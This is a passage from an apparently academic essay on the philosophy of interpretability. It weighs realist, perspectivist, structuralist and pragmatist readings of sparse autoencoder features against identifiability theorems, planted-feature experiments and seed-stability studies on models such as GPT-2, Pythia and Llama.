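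In 2004, P. D. Magnus and Craig Callender distinguished wholesale realism, which concerns all or most of successful science at once, from retail realism, which concerns particular things such as atoms. They thought wholesale arguments were hopeless because such arguments depend on a base rate that nobody knows. The no-miracles argument that Ayonrinde and Jaburi apply to features is open to this criticism. Suppose one of 1,000 candidate decompositions is true and certain to predict well, while each false one has a 5% chance of predicting well. The true decomposition is then 20 times as likely to predict well as any given false one. But about 50 false decompositions will also predict well, so one that does has only about a 2% chance of being true.

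The dispute about features can be argued case by case, because it concerns particular networks and methods. When researchers plant the features, they can count how often a successful dictionary is right. The readings as derived above also differ on matters of fact, such as whether disagreement depends on the seed or the settings. Fine's objection does succeed against versions of the readings that drop these factual commitments. A full realist who holds that the true list exists but that no method will ever reveal it has adopted an attitude that no experiment will bear on. The same is true of the choice between the weaker and stronger versions of structuralism.

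Others worry that a flexible reading can absorb any result. If seeds disagree, a perspectivist might decide that a seed is part of a standpoint after all, and a pragmatist can describe almost any finding as useful for something. Under the law of likelihood, a reading that accommodates every outcome is never refuted, but no outcome can support it strongly either. Suppose an experiment has ten possible outcomes. A flexible reading gives each a probability of 0.1, while a committed rival gives 0.7 to one outcome and divides the remaining 0.3 equally among the other nine. If the favoured outcome occurs, the evidence supports the committed reading by a ratio of 7. If any other outcome occurs, the evidence supports the flexible reading by a ratio of 3.

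The calculation works only if people commit to their predictions before the result is in. Afterwards, anyone can produce a version of their reading that makes that result certain, and that version will have the highest possible likelihood. Such maximally likely alternatives are the first problem Mayo raises in *Why the Law of Likelihood is bankrupt*. In the averaging formula above, the tailor-made version deserves only the weight it had before the experiment, which was presumably tiny. A perspectivist who makes the seed part of the standpoint also gives up most of the reading's content, because each training run then has its own standpoint and no two runs can conflict.

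For the structural reading, naming the relation in advance, as Newman's criticism requires, stops a structuralist from picking out whatever happened to persist, but the relation might still hold in every network, trained or not. Researchers often compare two networks by kernel alignment, which records how similar each network makes every pair of inputs and then checks whether the two sets of similarities correspond. High alignment can reflect chance agreement rather than shared structure. In *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Landau and Keren (2026) cite work by Gröger and colleagues (2026) in which many reported alignments disappeared once the comparison allowed for chance agreement in large networks. Landau and Keren themselves argue that alignment doesn't settle what an internal state represents. That argument doesn't affect a structural claim about vehicles, but the problem of chance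 agreement does.

A structuralist therefore also has to show that the named relation is absent, or much weaker, in a control such as the same architecture with random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends several controls that are easy to run, including a random rotation of the activation space. But a rotation preserves all distances and angles, so it cannot test a claim about them, because the result would be the same whether or not the network had learned anything.

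## Mathematical results and experiments with planted features

Researchers can check a dictionary against a known answer if they generate the activations themselves. They choose a list of directions, add a few together to make each activation vector, train SAEs on the vectors, and count how many of the planted directions the SAEs recover. These experiments, and the mathematics behind them, show how much disagreement to expect between two dictionaries even when there is a definite list of directions to find.

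### When the data determine the directions

Suppose the planted directions are $w_1, \ldots, w_n$ and every activation vector has the form

$$x = \sum_{i=1}^{n} f_i\, w_i$$

with at most $k$ nonzero strengths $f_i$. The order of the directions is arbitrary, and so is their scale, because doubling $w_i$ and halving $f_i$ leaves $x$ unchanged. The directions are identifiable if the data leave no freedom beyond order and scale.

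Christopher Hillar and Friedrich Sommer proved in 2015 that, under two conditions, any dictionary of the same size that rebuilds all the data exactly, with at most $k$ features active at a time, has the planted directions up to order and scale. The first condition is that any $2k$ of the planted directions are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a combination of the others. Otherwise, some combination of at most $2k$ directions would add up to zero, and moving half of its terms to the other side of the equation would give two different sparse codes for the same vector. The second condition is that the data contain enough examples of enough combinations of features.

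Real networks may not meet these conditions. SAEs reconstruct imperfectly, nobody knows $n$ or $k$, and training may not find the best dictionary. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a guarantee by Chen and colleagues (2025) that covers one SAE variant and assumes a particular model of how activations arise. It also cites Cui and colleagues (2025), who find that even the best possible SAE recovers the true features only under stringent sparsity conditions. A full realist who relies on a positive theorem has to show that the network meets the theorem's assumptions, or that small violations do little harm.

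Features that share a small subspace break the independence condition. Three or more features in one plane fail it as soon as two can be active at once, because any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent. In an extreme case given by Shi and colleagues, three unit vectors 120 degrees apart add up to zero, so an input with all three features active at equal strength produces the same vector as an input with none. If only one feature were active at a time, the vectors would lie along three rays and the directions would be easy to identify. Identifiability therefore depends on how many features are active together as well as on how many dimensions they share.

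### Match counts in a crowded plane

Now suppose the activation vectors fill a plane evenly in every direction. SAE strengths cannot be negative, so a dictionary needs at least three decoder directions to rebuild every point. Put them at 0, 120 and 240 degrees and call them $t_1$, $t_2$ and $t_3$. A point at distance $r$ from the origin and at an angle $\varphi$ between 0 and 120 degrees is

$$x = \frac{r}{\sin 120^\circ}\Big[\sin(120^\circ - \varphi)\, t_1 + \sin(\varphi)\, t_2\Big]$$

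Both strengths are nonnegative, and the same construction works in the other two thirds of the plane, so the dictionary reconstructs every point exactly with at most two active features.

A copy of the dictionary rotated by 60 degrees also rebuilds every point exactly. An L1 penalty doesn't favour either dictionary, because the strengths add up to about $1.65r$ for both when averaged over all angles. The sum is $r$ for a point along one of the directions and $2r$ for a point midway between two of them. But each rotated direction is 60 degrees from its nearest neighbours in the original, a cosine of 0.5, so at a cosine threshold of 0.7 the two dictionaries share no features, although their subspaces are identical.

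With four directions 90 degrees apart, the worst possible rotation is 45 degrees. The nearest cosine is then 0.707, so every feature still has a match. For $n$ evenly spaced directions, the nearest cosine in the worst case is $\cos(180^\circ/n)$, which is 0.81 for five directions and 0.99 for twenty. The data don't favour one rotation over another in any of these cases, so the units are equally arbitrary. The match count rises only because the directions are closer together. It also depends on the threshold, since at 0.75 the same 45-degree rotation of the four-direction dictionary would leave no matches.

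Crowding matters less in larger spaces. The chance that a random direction has a cosine of at least 0.7 with a given direction is 25% in a plane, 15% in three dimensions and under 1% in ten. In the 768-dimensional activation space of GPT-2, a small language model that OpenAI released in 2019, the nearest of 16,384 random directions would typically have a cosine of only about 0.14 with the given one. A match at 0.7 is therefore very unlikely to be chance if features range over the whole space, but it could easily be chance if they all lie in one plane.

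### Twenty features in one plane

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, tested whether a shared subspace is enough to make features change with the seed. They planted 100 directions in a 32-dimensional space, of which 80 were generic and 20 lay in one plane. Each activation vector was the sum of eight planted directions, all at strength 1. They trained TopK autoencoders from several seeds and measured how often each learned feature reappeared in another run, counting any feature with a cosine of at least 0.7 to it as a match. The reappearance rate was close to 1 for features matching generic directions and about 0.25 for features matching directions in the plane. The autoencoders also recovered the generic directions almost perfectly, but not those in the plane. Both differences remained when the researchers varied the dimension of the shared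 subspace and the number of active features.

The independence condition accounts for this split. Any 16 generic directions in a 32-dimensional space are almost certainly independent, but any three of the 20 directions in the plane are dependent. Hillar and Sommer's theorem covers only whole dictionaries, so it doesn't guarantee that the generic features are recovered when others violate the condition, though they were in this experiment.

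The features that did not reappear across seeds still spanned subspaces that were clearly more alike from seed to seed than chance would produce. Gerasimov and colleagues conclude that each seed produces a different basis (a set of directions that spans the space) within a shared subspace.

This explanation seems incomplete. If each run placed 20 random directions in the plane, the chance that a given direction had no match in another run would be $0.747^{20}$, or about 0.003, so nearly every feature would reappear. A rate of 0.25 suggests that many of the learned directions pointed partly out of the plane, perhaps because they mixed in generic features.

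The planted directions were also easier to find than the SAE results suggest. All strengths were 1, so whenever exactly one of the 20 features was active, its contribution to the activation vector was one of only 20 possible vectors. If all 100 features were equally likely to be active, this happened on about a third of inputs. Gerasimov and colleagues used this regularity in a further test. They took inputs on which the autoencoder used exactly one unstable feature, added the reconstruction error to that feature's direction, and clustered the results. The cluster centres were much closer to the planted directions than the unstable directions had been.

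So the autoencoders had not used all the information in the data about the true features. The method requires knowing the number of features in advance, which nobody knows for a real network. When the researchers froze the corrected directions and retrained the encoder, reconstruction did not improve, so the training objective evidently did little to favor directions closer to the true ones.

Runs with different seeds still differed on a fifth of the features, even though there was a definite list of 100. Such differences are therefore less improbable under full realism than they first appear. To use invented numbers, if they have probability 0.7 under the structural reading and 0.1 under full realism, the likelihood ratio is 7 in favour of the structural reading. If crowded subspaces are common enough to raise the probability under full realism to 0.4, the ratio falls to 1.75.

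The planted experiment shows that a shared subspace is sufficient to produce instability, but it doesn't measure how common such subspaces are. Gerasimov and colleagues say explicitly that it doesn't prove every unstable feature in a real model arises this way. The experiment also has no later layers that could use the features. The 20 directions in the plane are the true ones only because the researchers generated the data from them. In a trained network, a realist would have to say what makes one set of directions the true set. The natural answer is that later layers respond to those directions, and testing this requires interventions.

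### Curved sets of concepts

Sometimes one concept occupies a whole plane. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found the days of the week arranged around a circle in the activations of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, temperatures along a line and years along a helix. They call these low-dimensional, often curved sets manifolds. To test whether the model uses these manifolds, they moved an activation vector step by step from the centre of one group of examples to the next, such as from Wednesday to Thursday. The model's predictions changed smoothly along the way.

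A single number, the angle, locates a point on a circle, but the circle lies in a two-dimensional plane. A dictionary can capture the circle globally, with a small fixed group of features that span the plane and vary smoothly in strength from day to day. It can also capture the circle locally, with each feature active on only one stretch, such as the middle of the week. Bhalla and colleagues call this local tiling shattering when the features barely overlap, and dilution when many redundant features cover each stretch.

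They also prove a theorem about global capture. Suppose a manifold lies in a $k$-dimensional subspace and the dictionary contains $k$ features that span this subspace. Suppose also that the cosine between any two decoder directions in the dictionary is at most $\mu$ in absolute value, where

$$\mu < \frac{1}{2k - 1}$$

If the reconstruction error is small, an idealised encoder then captures the manifold globally with a similarly small error.

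The theorem assumes a dictionary that already contains a suitable group of features. It doesn't show that training will find such a group, or that only one exists, since a rotated pair of directions spans the same plane. The idealised encoder can also use negative strengths. An ordinary SAE can't, so it needs at least three directions to cover a whole circle. Among any three directions in a plane, some pair has a cosine of at least 0.5 in absolute value, which exceeds the limit on $\mu$ of 1/3 for a circle ($k = 2$). The theorem therefore doesn't apply to ordinary SAEs in the simplest curved case.

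Bhalla and colleagues next planted 48 manifolds, including circles, spheres, helices and Möbius strips, in a 128-dimensional space. Each test input combined four of them. They trained TopK autoencoders with 512 features, allowing between 3 and 25 to be active at once. Global capture was best at about four active features. When fewer were active, unrelated manifolds shared features, and when many more were active, redundant features covered each manifold. The planted manifolds were the same throughout, so the sparsity setting alone determined whether a dictionary contained compact groups or fragments. A perspectivist would predict this dependence on the setting, but a full realist can say that the 48 manifolds are the true units and that the dictionaries only divide them up differently. Bhalla and colleagues lean towards the realist's choice of units, proposing geometric objects as the basic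 units of interpretability.

None of the five kinds of SAE that Bhalla and colleagues trained on Llama captured the manifolds compactly, since rebuilding a manifold took many more features than it has dimensions. On the helix of years, some features followed the last digit and were active once every ten years, while others marked the decade. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that SAEs trained with different seeds learn different features because one manifold permits many equivalent bases and tilings. This is plausible, but their experiment with planted features doesn't test it, because they varied the sparsity and not the seed.

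Their results also bear on which relations a structuralist should name. Cosines between decoder directions are a poor way to find the features that belong to one manifold, because features that span a plane may be perpendicular, and features that cover neighbouring stretches needn't point in similar directions. Patterns of joint activity worked better. The researchers fitted an Ising model to data on which features were on or off, to estimate whether each pair tends to be active together or to exclude each other, after allowing for all the other features. On the planted data, the groups found this way agreed with the planted manifolds. On Llama, the method separated features for days, colours and temperatures, which cosines failed to do, but this test used only three features per concept, and the researchers had chosen them with the help of labels.

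Bhalla and colleagues compared different kinds of SAE trained on Llama. The decoder directions matched only weakly across SAEs, but the patterns of feature activity over the points of a single manifold matched strongly. Structuralists predict this result, but it is weaker evidence for their reading than it appears. As Bhalla and colleagues point out, an SAE that reconstructs well must preserve the geometry of the activations. Accurate SAEs should therefore represent the shape of a manifold similarly to some extent, whether or not the network has units of its own. Structuralists need a relation that persists across dictionaries and that accurate reconstruction doesn't already guarantee.

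### Recovery at the right and wrong settings

Experiments with planted features also show how much of the disagreement between settings can be error. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment by Chen and colleagues with 128 planted features, in which a feature counted as recovered at an alignment of 0.9. A TopK autoencoder with 20 active features recovered 98.4% of them, and one with 50 recovered 23.4%. Chen and colleagues' method assigns features to groups and gives each group a target for how often its features are active. It recovered 100% when the targets covered the true frequencies and 3.9% when they did not.

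The planted features were the same in every run, so there was a right answer, and the dictionary with 50 active features was a poor one. Calling it correct from its own standpoint would be a mistake. A perspectivist who finds that a trained network's dictionaries vary with sparsity has to rule out the possibility that some of them are poor in the same way, for example with the ablation tests that would separate features from artefacts.

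The planted features were recovered almost perfectly at a suitable setting, so if a trained network's features were equally simple, some setting should bring all runs into close agreement. If no setting does, full realists also face a difficulty, because they have to suppose that the real features are more crowded, more curved or otherwise harder to find.

### Random directions and untrained networks

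A trained network comes with no list of true features to check against, so researchers use indirect measures of quality. They use random baselines to test whether those measures can tell good features from bad. Shi and colleagues report a study by Korznikov and colleagues (2026) that constrained SAEs so their feature directions stayed close to their random starting points and reflected almost nothing about the network. These SAEs scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations.

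Two such autoencoders with different seeds would share almost no features, since random directions in a large space almost never reach a cosine of 0.7. Autoencoders can therefore score well even when their features are almost entirely different. This is awkward for a full realist who treats the scores as evidence of true features. It is also awkward for a pragmatist who accepts trained features because they are useful, since if nearly random directions serve a purpose as well as trained ones, usefulness for that purpose gives no reason to prefer the trained dictionary.

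Heap and colleagues (2025) instead trained SAEs on transformers, the architecture behind most language models, with random weights. They then used automatic interpretation, in which a language model describes each feature and the description is scored on how well it predicts when the feature is active. According to Lamsiyah and colleagues, the random and trained networks received similar overall scores in several of the settings tested.

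Descriptions of a random network's features can be accurate, because such a network still turns different words into different activation vectors, so a feature can respond reliably to a word. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a similar case, in which a simple classifier predicted the sentiment of film reviews with some success from the activations of a randomly initialised BERT, a language model from Google. Shi and colleagues also cite a proof by Hänni and colleagues (2024) that suitable random layers make every pairwise AND of their inputs readable, where an AND is a signal that two inputs are both present. An accurate description of what a feature responds to therefore doesn't establish that training produced the feature or that the network uses it.

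Agreement between seeds is better at distinguishing a trained network from a random one. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs with the same settings on a trained GPT-2 and on a randomly initialised one. On the trained network, a large set of features reappeared in at least 95% of runs across a wide range of cosine thresholds. On the random network, that set was much smaller, and most features reappeared in almost no other run. Descriptions of the random network's features could still score highly.

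Part of that last result may be due to a lenient test. According to the paper, a language model judged 14 passages per feature: two with the strongest activations, ten from importance sampling and two chosen at random. Importance sampling usually favours passages where the feature is active. If the feature was active in all ten of those passages, a model that always answered "active" would be right on at least 12 of the 14, or 86%.

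The collapse on the random network is evidence against the idea that SAEs trained on the same data would produce recurring features from any network. It makes full realism and perspectivism more credible for the features that recur, because both predict that runs from one standpoint will agree. It supports the structural reading less, because Gerasimov and colleagues ran the random-network control on matched features, not shared subspaces. A random network's activations may also concentrate in some directions, in which case dictionaries trained on them could share subspaces too.

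Some of the collapse might instead come from the SAE settings, which were the same for both networks and may have suited the trained one better. Chen and colleagues' figures show that the wrong sparsity can badly damage recovery. Repeating the control at several sparsity levels would test this explanation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also suggests controls less drastic than randomising every weight, such as using partly trained networks or resetting one block of layers at a time. If recurring features reflect what the network has learned, their number should grow as training proceeds and fall when researchers reset the layers that produce them.

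## Repeated runs and different methods on one network

Agreement between seeds also bears on the three readings. Full realism and perspectivism predict that the same features will recur across seeds, while structuralism predicts that only the relations among features will recur.

In most of these experiments, the seed changed only the starting weights. Paulo and Belrose, like Gerasimov and colleagues, gave every run the same data in the same order. A feature that reappears under a new seed might not reappear if the data were reshuffled, so these experiments may understate how much features vary between separate training runs.

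### How many features come back

The 30% overlap that Paulo and Belrose found on Llama 3 8B comes from dictionaries of about 131,000 features. On Pythia 160M, a much smaller language model, two dictionaries of 32,768 features shared 42%. Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more dictionaries on Pythia, for nine in total. If every feature had the same 42% chance of appearing in any other run, only $0.58^8$, or about 1.3%, would have appeared in none of the other eight. The actual figure was about 35%, so features evidently differ a great deal in how reproducible they are.

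A perspectivist can reply that each run finds only part of one correct list of features. If so, pooling enough runs should eventually find everything on it. Paulo and Belrose found that the share of features unique to one run was still falling slowly at nine runs, and that a curve levelling off above zero fitted the decline better than one falling to zero. But nine runs are few for such an extrapolation, and a very long list would produce much the same results over that range.

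The unmatched features were often easy to interpret. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and a language model given that description could predict fairly accurately when the feature was active. Its assigned counterpart in the other run had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 with it and responded to something else. So an accurate description of a feature doesn't guarantee that the feature will appear in a second run.

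Gerasimov and colleagues compared 96 runs instead of a few. They trained TopK autoencoders with 16,384 features, 64 active at a time, on layer 7 of GPT-2. For each feature in one run, they counted how many of the other 95 runs contained a match (a cosine of at least 0.7). They called a feature stable if it had a match in at least 95% of those runs and unstable if it had one in at most 5%. About 52% of features were stable and 10% unstable, although elsewhere in the paper they report 45% and 8% for the same layer and dictionary size.

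The average feature had about a 75% chance of reappearing in any one other run. This figure, rather than the 52%, is the right one to compare with Paulo and Belrose's 42%. Several differences could explain the remaining gap. Paulo and Belrose also required the encoder templates to match, and they used a different model, a different site in the network and a larger dictionary. The share of unstable features also varies widely. It was only 0.5% at layer 18 of Google's Gemma 2 2B but 22% at layer 4 of GPT-2.

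Unstable features matter less to the network's output than stable ones. Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones, to make up for the unstable features' lower activity, but removing the unstable ones still did less damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions. The two groups' descriptions also differ. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of descriptions of unstable features (for example, "the substring 'Tor' at the start of words") but in only 11% of descriptions of stable features. The word "phrase" appeared in 4% of descriptions of unstable features and 32% of descriptions of stable ones.

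Full realists and perspectivists can therefore explain the instability by supposing that the true list contains a great many minor spelling features and that each dictionary has room for only a few. Each run had about 1,600 unstable features. If a run draws these at random from a longer list, and each has at most a 5% chance of being drawn again, the list must contain at least 32,000. That isn't absurd, because English has a lot of letter patterns. If this explanation is right, larger dictionaries should have a smaller share of unstable features, because they have room for more of the list. Quadrupling the dictionary lowered the unstable share from 8% to 5% at layer 7 of GPT-2, but raised it from 6% to 47% at layer 7 of Pythia 160M.

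### Longer training and other sparsity rules

If the disagreement came from estimation error, more training should remove it. Gerasimov and colleagues varied training from 10 million to 10 billion tokens. The unstable share fell at first and then levelled off near 8%. The stable share kept rising, but more and more slowly. So most of the remaining instability in this setting doesn't come from a shortage of data.

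The differences between runs could still come from the search for a good dictionary. Paulo and Belrose point out that the training loss has many local optima, which are solutions that no small change can improve, and runs with different seeds may end in different ones. Gerasimov and colleagues tested whether a more reproducible solution existed. They pooled the features of several runs, removed near-duplicates, and started a new dictionary from the 16,384 features that reappeared most often. After brief further training, it reconstructed the activations almost as well as an ordinary dictionary and contained far fewer unstable features. This gives realists some support, because a good dictionary made mainly of recurring units exists and single runs don't find it. However, the further training made some of the chosen features less reproducible, so the loss function doesn't itself favour such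 a dictionary.

The rule that enforces sparsity makes a large difference. The table gives part of a comparison by Gerasimov and colleagues. All the results in it are for layer 7 of GPT-2 with 16,384 features. Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the dictionary reproduces. A JumpReLU SAE learns a separate activation threshold for each feature.

| Sparsity rule | Active features per input | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
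|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| L1 penalty | 91 | 85.6% | 0.6% | 76.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 3.8% | 60.2% |

With about 60 features active, the L1 dictionary is far more stable than the TopK one but reconstructs less well. Poorer reconstruction can't fully account for the difference in stability, because the L1 dictionary with 91 active features explains almost as much variance as the TopK dictionary with 32, and its unstable share is about a ninth as large. Paulo and Belrose also found more overlap with L1 penalties than with TopK.

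The network and the data are the same in every row, so much of the instability must come from the SAE. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) draws a similar contrast between SAEs and older dictionary-learning algorithms, whose solutions it describes as often identifiable in practice as well as in theory. This weakens the argument from TopK runs against full realism, because a realist can attribute the instability to the SAE.

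The same reasoning limits what a realist can claim from the stable rows. Suppose the data show only that two numbers add up to 10. A method that always picks the pair with the smallest sum of squares will report 5 and 5 every time. The answer is reproducible, but the equal split comes from the method rather than the data. An L1 penalty may likewise select one set of features among several that fit the network equally well.

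Runs of TopK autoencoders agree less when more features are allowed to be active. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained autoencoders from three seeds at each of three sparsity levels on Pythia 70M, whose activation space has 512 dimensions. They counted a feature as stable if it had a match in both other runs. The share of stable features was 64% with 64 active features, 56% with 128 and 3% with 256. Many features had died at 256, but only about 16% of the live ones were stable.

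The mathematics of identifiability makes this drop less surprising. Hillar and Sommer's theorem requires any $2k$ of the directions to be linearly independent, and a 512-dimensional space allows at most 512 independent directions, so $k = 256$ is the largest value that can meet the requirement. A perspectivist can count sparsity as part of the standpoint, but the standpoint at $k = 256$ hardly picks out any features.

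### Whether the unstable features share a subspace

Gerasimov and colleagues extend their shared-subspace explanation from planted features to GPT-2. This result strongly favors the structural reading, but the evidence from GPT-2 is weaker than that from the planted features.

They measured how many dimensions each group of features occupies by its effective rank. A set of directions has a singular value for each axis of the space it spans, which records how far the set extends along that axis. If $p_i$ is the $i$-th singular value divided by the sum of them all, then

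$$\mathrm{ER} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big)$$

A set that extends equally along $r$ axes has an effective rank of $r$. The unstable features had an effective rank of about 450 to 500, or 59% to 65% of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, compared with about 620 for equally large samples of stable features.

Next, Gerasimov and colleagues took the main axes of the unstable features in one run and measured how much of the variance in another run's unstable features they captured. The axes captured nearly as much as the other run's own axes did. But a subspace of several hundred dimensions captures much of the variance by chance. A random subspace of dimension $r$ in a space of dimension $d$ captures $r/d$ of the variance on average, so 450 random axes would capture 59%. The paper gives a random baseline for the planted features but not for GPT-2.

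Even that baseline would be lenient, because an SAE learns to reconstruct activations, which vary much more in some directions than in others. Any two sets of its features may therefore overlap more than random directions would. A stricter test would use the main axes of an equally large set of stable features from the first run. If these captured another run's unstable features just as well, the unstable features would not occupy a distinct subspace.

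Gerasimov and colleagues provide better evidence with a classifier trained to recognise unstable features by their decoder directions. It worked almost as well on a run left out of its training. Its F1 score, which combines the share of flagged features that are unstable with the share of unstable features it flags, levelled off at about 0.7. Flagging every feature would score about 0.18 if one in ten is unstable. The unstable features therefore lie in a similar region in every run, but this doesn't show that one run's features there are a rotated version of another's.

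The numbers also fit poorly with rotation inside one large subspace. In the planted experiment, 20 unstable features shared two dimensions, or ten per dimension, while the 80 generic features had 2.5 per dimension. In GPT-2, about 1,600 unstable features occupy some 500 dimensions, or roughly three per dimension, while the 8,500 stable ones have at least 11 per dimension. By this crude count, the stable features are more crowded than the unstable ones, the reverse of the planted experiment. Rotation might still explain the instability if the unstable features belonged to many small subspaces that together fill 500 dimensions, but the published analysis covers only the group as a whole.

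Lim and colleagues measured crowding directly, as a feature's average cosine with its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. Crowded features were more reproducible, although the researchers had expected them to be less so because a crowded region would leave room for rotation. With 64 features active, a randomly chosen stable feature was more crowded than a randomly chosen unstable one about 82% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. How often a feature was active predicted its stability much less well, at 61%.

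A feature with many close neighbours might simply be more likely to have a match within the threshold. To check this, Lim and colleagues compared what the matched features respond to, which is separate from their direction. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, prove that features can match perfectly in one respect and not at all in the other, even when both dictionaries reconstruct the activations exactly. For example, one feature may be active only on weekdays and another only at weekends, yet both may add the same vector, so their cosine is 1. Two features may also always be active together but have perpendicular directions.

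The two measures agreed in the dictionaries that Lim and colleagues trained. The median correlation between the activity of a stable feature and that of its best match was 0.90, compared with 0.03 or less for the second-best match. The correlation was highest, at 0.95, in the most crowded tenth of features. Lim and colleagues also rotated the other dictionary at random, which keeps its internal geometry but destroys any correspondence. Crowding then predicted nothing, so chance matches in dense regions don't explain the result.

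Lim and colleagues present the correlations as evidence against the subspace account. The correlations do show that a stable feature's match is the same feature and not an arbitrary neighbour, but Gerasimov and colleagues proposed the account for unstable features, which the correlations leave out. The crowding result is stronger evidence against the account, because it makes tightly packed planes an unlikely cause of most instability. Larger subspaces could still cause instability. For example, ten perpendicular directions and their opposites cover a ten-dimensional subspace, and a rotated copy would cover the same one. No two of these directions have a positive cosine, so they would count as uncrowded.

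Lim and colleagues also raise the possibility that isolated features are leftovers from the random starting weights. Such leftovers would be nearly perpendicular to one another, and therefore isolated, and they would differ in every run. They would carry no information about the network, so they would not support a structural reading. This explanation does not fit the GPT-2 results well, because random leftovers should spread over all 768 dimensions, while the unstable features spread over fewer dimensions than the stable ones. Researchers could test it by saving the starting weights and measuring how far each unstable feature moved.

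### What high consistency would show

Some researchers think the disagreement mostly reflects poorly chosen settings. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs* that SAE developers should aim for agreement between runs and report it routinely. They measure agreement by matching the features of two dictionaries one to one and averaging the absolute cosine similarity over all pairs. The best TopK dictionaries on Pythia 160M reached about 0.80.

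This figure is an average cosine, not a share of features, so it conflicts less with the other studies than it may seem to. Lim and colleagues found an average best-match cosine of 0.80 on the same model in runs where 67% of features were stable, which means that an average of 0.80 is compatible with a third of the features failing to recur reliably. Song and colleagues also chose the settings that gave the highest agreement for each kind of SAE, so their figure measures attainable rather than typical agreement.

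They rank TopK above the L1 penalty, contrary to both Paulo and Belrose and Gerasimov and colleagues. This may be partly because their L1 dictionaries contained many features that were almost never active, which match poorly and lower the average over the whole dictionary. For TopK, the average cosine rose from 0.51 for the rarest features to 0.96 for the most common. Comparisons of consistency between kinds of SAE should therefore state the settings and whether rare features count.

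Song and colleagues also have a theoretical argument. Training a TopK autoencoder favors exact sparsity, low reconstruction error and a dictionary in which different sparse codes give different vectors. If training achieved all three perfectly on suitable data, the identifiability theorem would guarantee the same dictionary on every run. But the version of the theorem they use requires $k\binom{n}{k}^2$ suitably chosen examples for a dictionary of $n$ features with $k$ active. For 16,384 features with 64 active, that is more than $10^{360}$ examples, so the guarantee doesn't cover real dictionaries. Fewer examples can be enough, since their small test recovered 16 planted features almost perfectly from 50,000 examples, when the formula gives 940,800.

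Another of their planted experiments supports the full realist more. With 80 true features and room for 160, the best-matching learned features had an average cosine of 0.95 with the true ones, while two runs averaged only 0.77 with each other. The second average includes the 80 surplus features, which had no true features left to match. Runs can therefore disagree considerably even when each has found all the true features, so disagreement between dictionaries with more features than the true list is weaker evidence against realism than it looks.

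High consistency wouldn't prove realism. Fixing the seed makes two runs identical without revealing anything about the network, and a rigid method can have nearly the same effect. Full realism and perspectivism both predict high consistency, so finding it doesn't help to choose between them, but it does favour both over the version of structuralism in which the units are freely exchangeable.

A pragmatist can value stability for practical reasons. Song and colleagues reply to Paulo and Belrose that even a merely useful decomposition becomes more useful if its parts are stable, since researchers can then reuse each other's labels. For a pragmatist, though, stability is then one purpose among several, and they may prefer an unstable dictionary when it does another job better.

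### Different methods on the same layer

Changing the method is a stronger test of the readings than changing the seed, because a perspectivist counts the method as part of the standpoint, while a full realist expects good methods to converge.

Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, compared three objectives for training sparse dictionaries on layer 6 of GPT-2. All used an L1 penalty, and each dictionary began with 46,080 features. The local objective, used for ordinary SAEs, rewards reconstructing the layer's activations. The end-to-end objective instead rewards matching GPT-2's output probabilities when the later layers run on the reconstruction. The combined objective rewards matching both the output probabilities and the later layers' activations.

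Runs with different seeds found similar features under both the local and the combined objectives, but very different features under the purely end-to-end objective. The end-to-end dictionaries reproduced GPT-2's output about as well as the local ones, but the activations in later layers were much further from the originals. Matching the output alone therefore did little to determine which features a run found. It also let the dictionary reproduce the output through computations that GPT-2 doesn't normally use, so a realist can reasonably discount these features.

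The comparison between the local and combined objectives is more useful, because both were stable. Many features of the combined dictionary had a close counterpart in the local one, as a realist predicts, but others had none, as a perspectivist predicts. Braun and colleagues compared the dictionaries by cosines, which doesn't show whether a short rule could translate the unmatched features from one dictionary into the other. Without such a rule, the result only partly fits the perspectival prediction. A realist can add that some of the local dictionary's features represent patterns in the text that GPT-2 barely uses.

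Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, compared a learned dictionary with the network's own neurons. A transcoder resembles an SAE, but it is trained to predict a feedforward layer's output from its input, without access to the neurons inside the layer. They called a transcoder feature a neuron feature if its encoder and decoder directions both closely matched those of one neuron, usually with a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7. In the late layers of 13 public transcoders, neuron features accounted for around half of all feature activity.

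They then trained transcoders from two seeds on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B. In a dictionary of about 32,000 features, some 8,100 were neuron features, and 94% of these recurred in the other run, compared with only about 9% of the rest. The pattern weakened with size, and in a dictionary of a million features, slightly less than half of the recurring features were neuron features. That dictionary had about 22,000 recurring features, close to the layer's neuron count of 20,480 when positive and negative activity are counted separately.

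On Schupbach's account of robustness, this agreement is stronger evidence than a repeat run with another seed. The neurons' directions come straight from the network's weights, so they don't depend on the transcoder's sparsity penalty or random start. A transcoder that recovers them has found units that are already separate in the architecture. The neuron features alone also matched the layer's responses to small input changes as well as the full transcoder did, with a cosine of about 0.3, while the remaining features reached about 0.05. Even the higher cosine is low, so the full transcoder describes the layer's local behaviour poorly.

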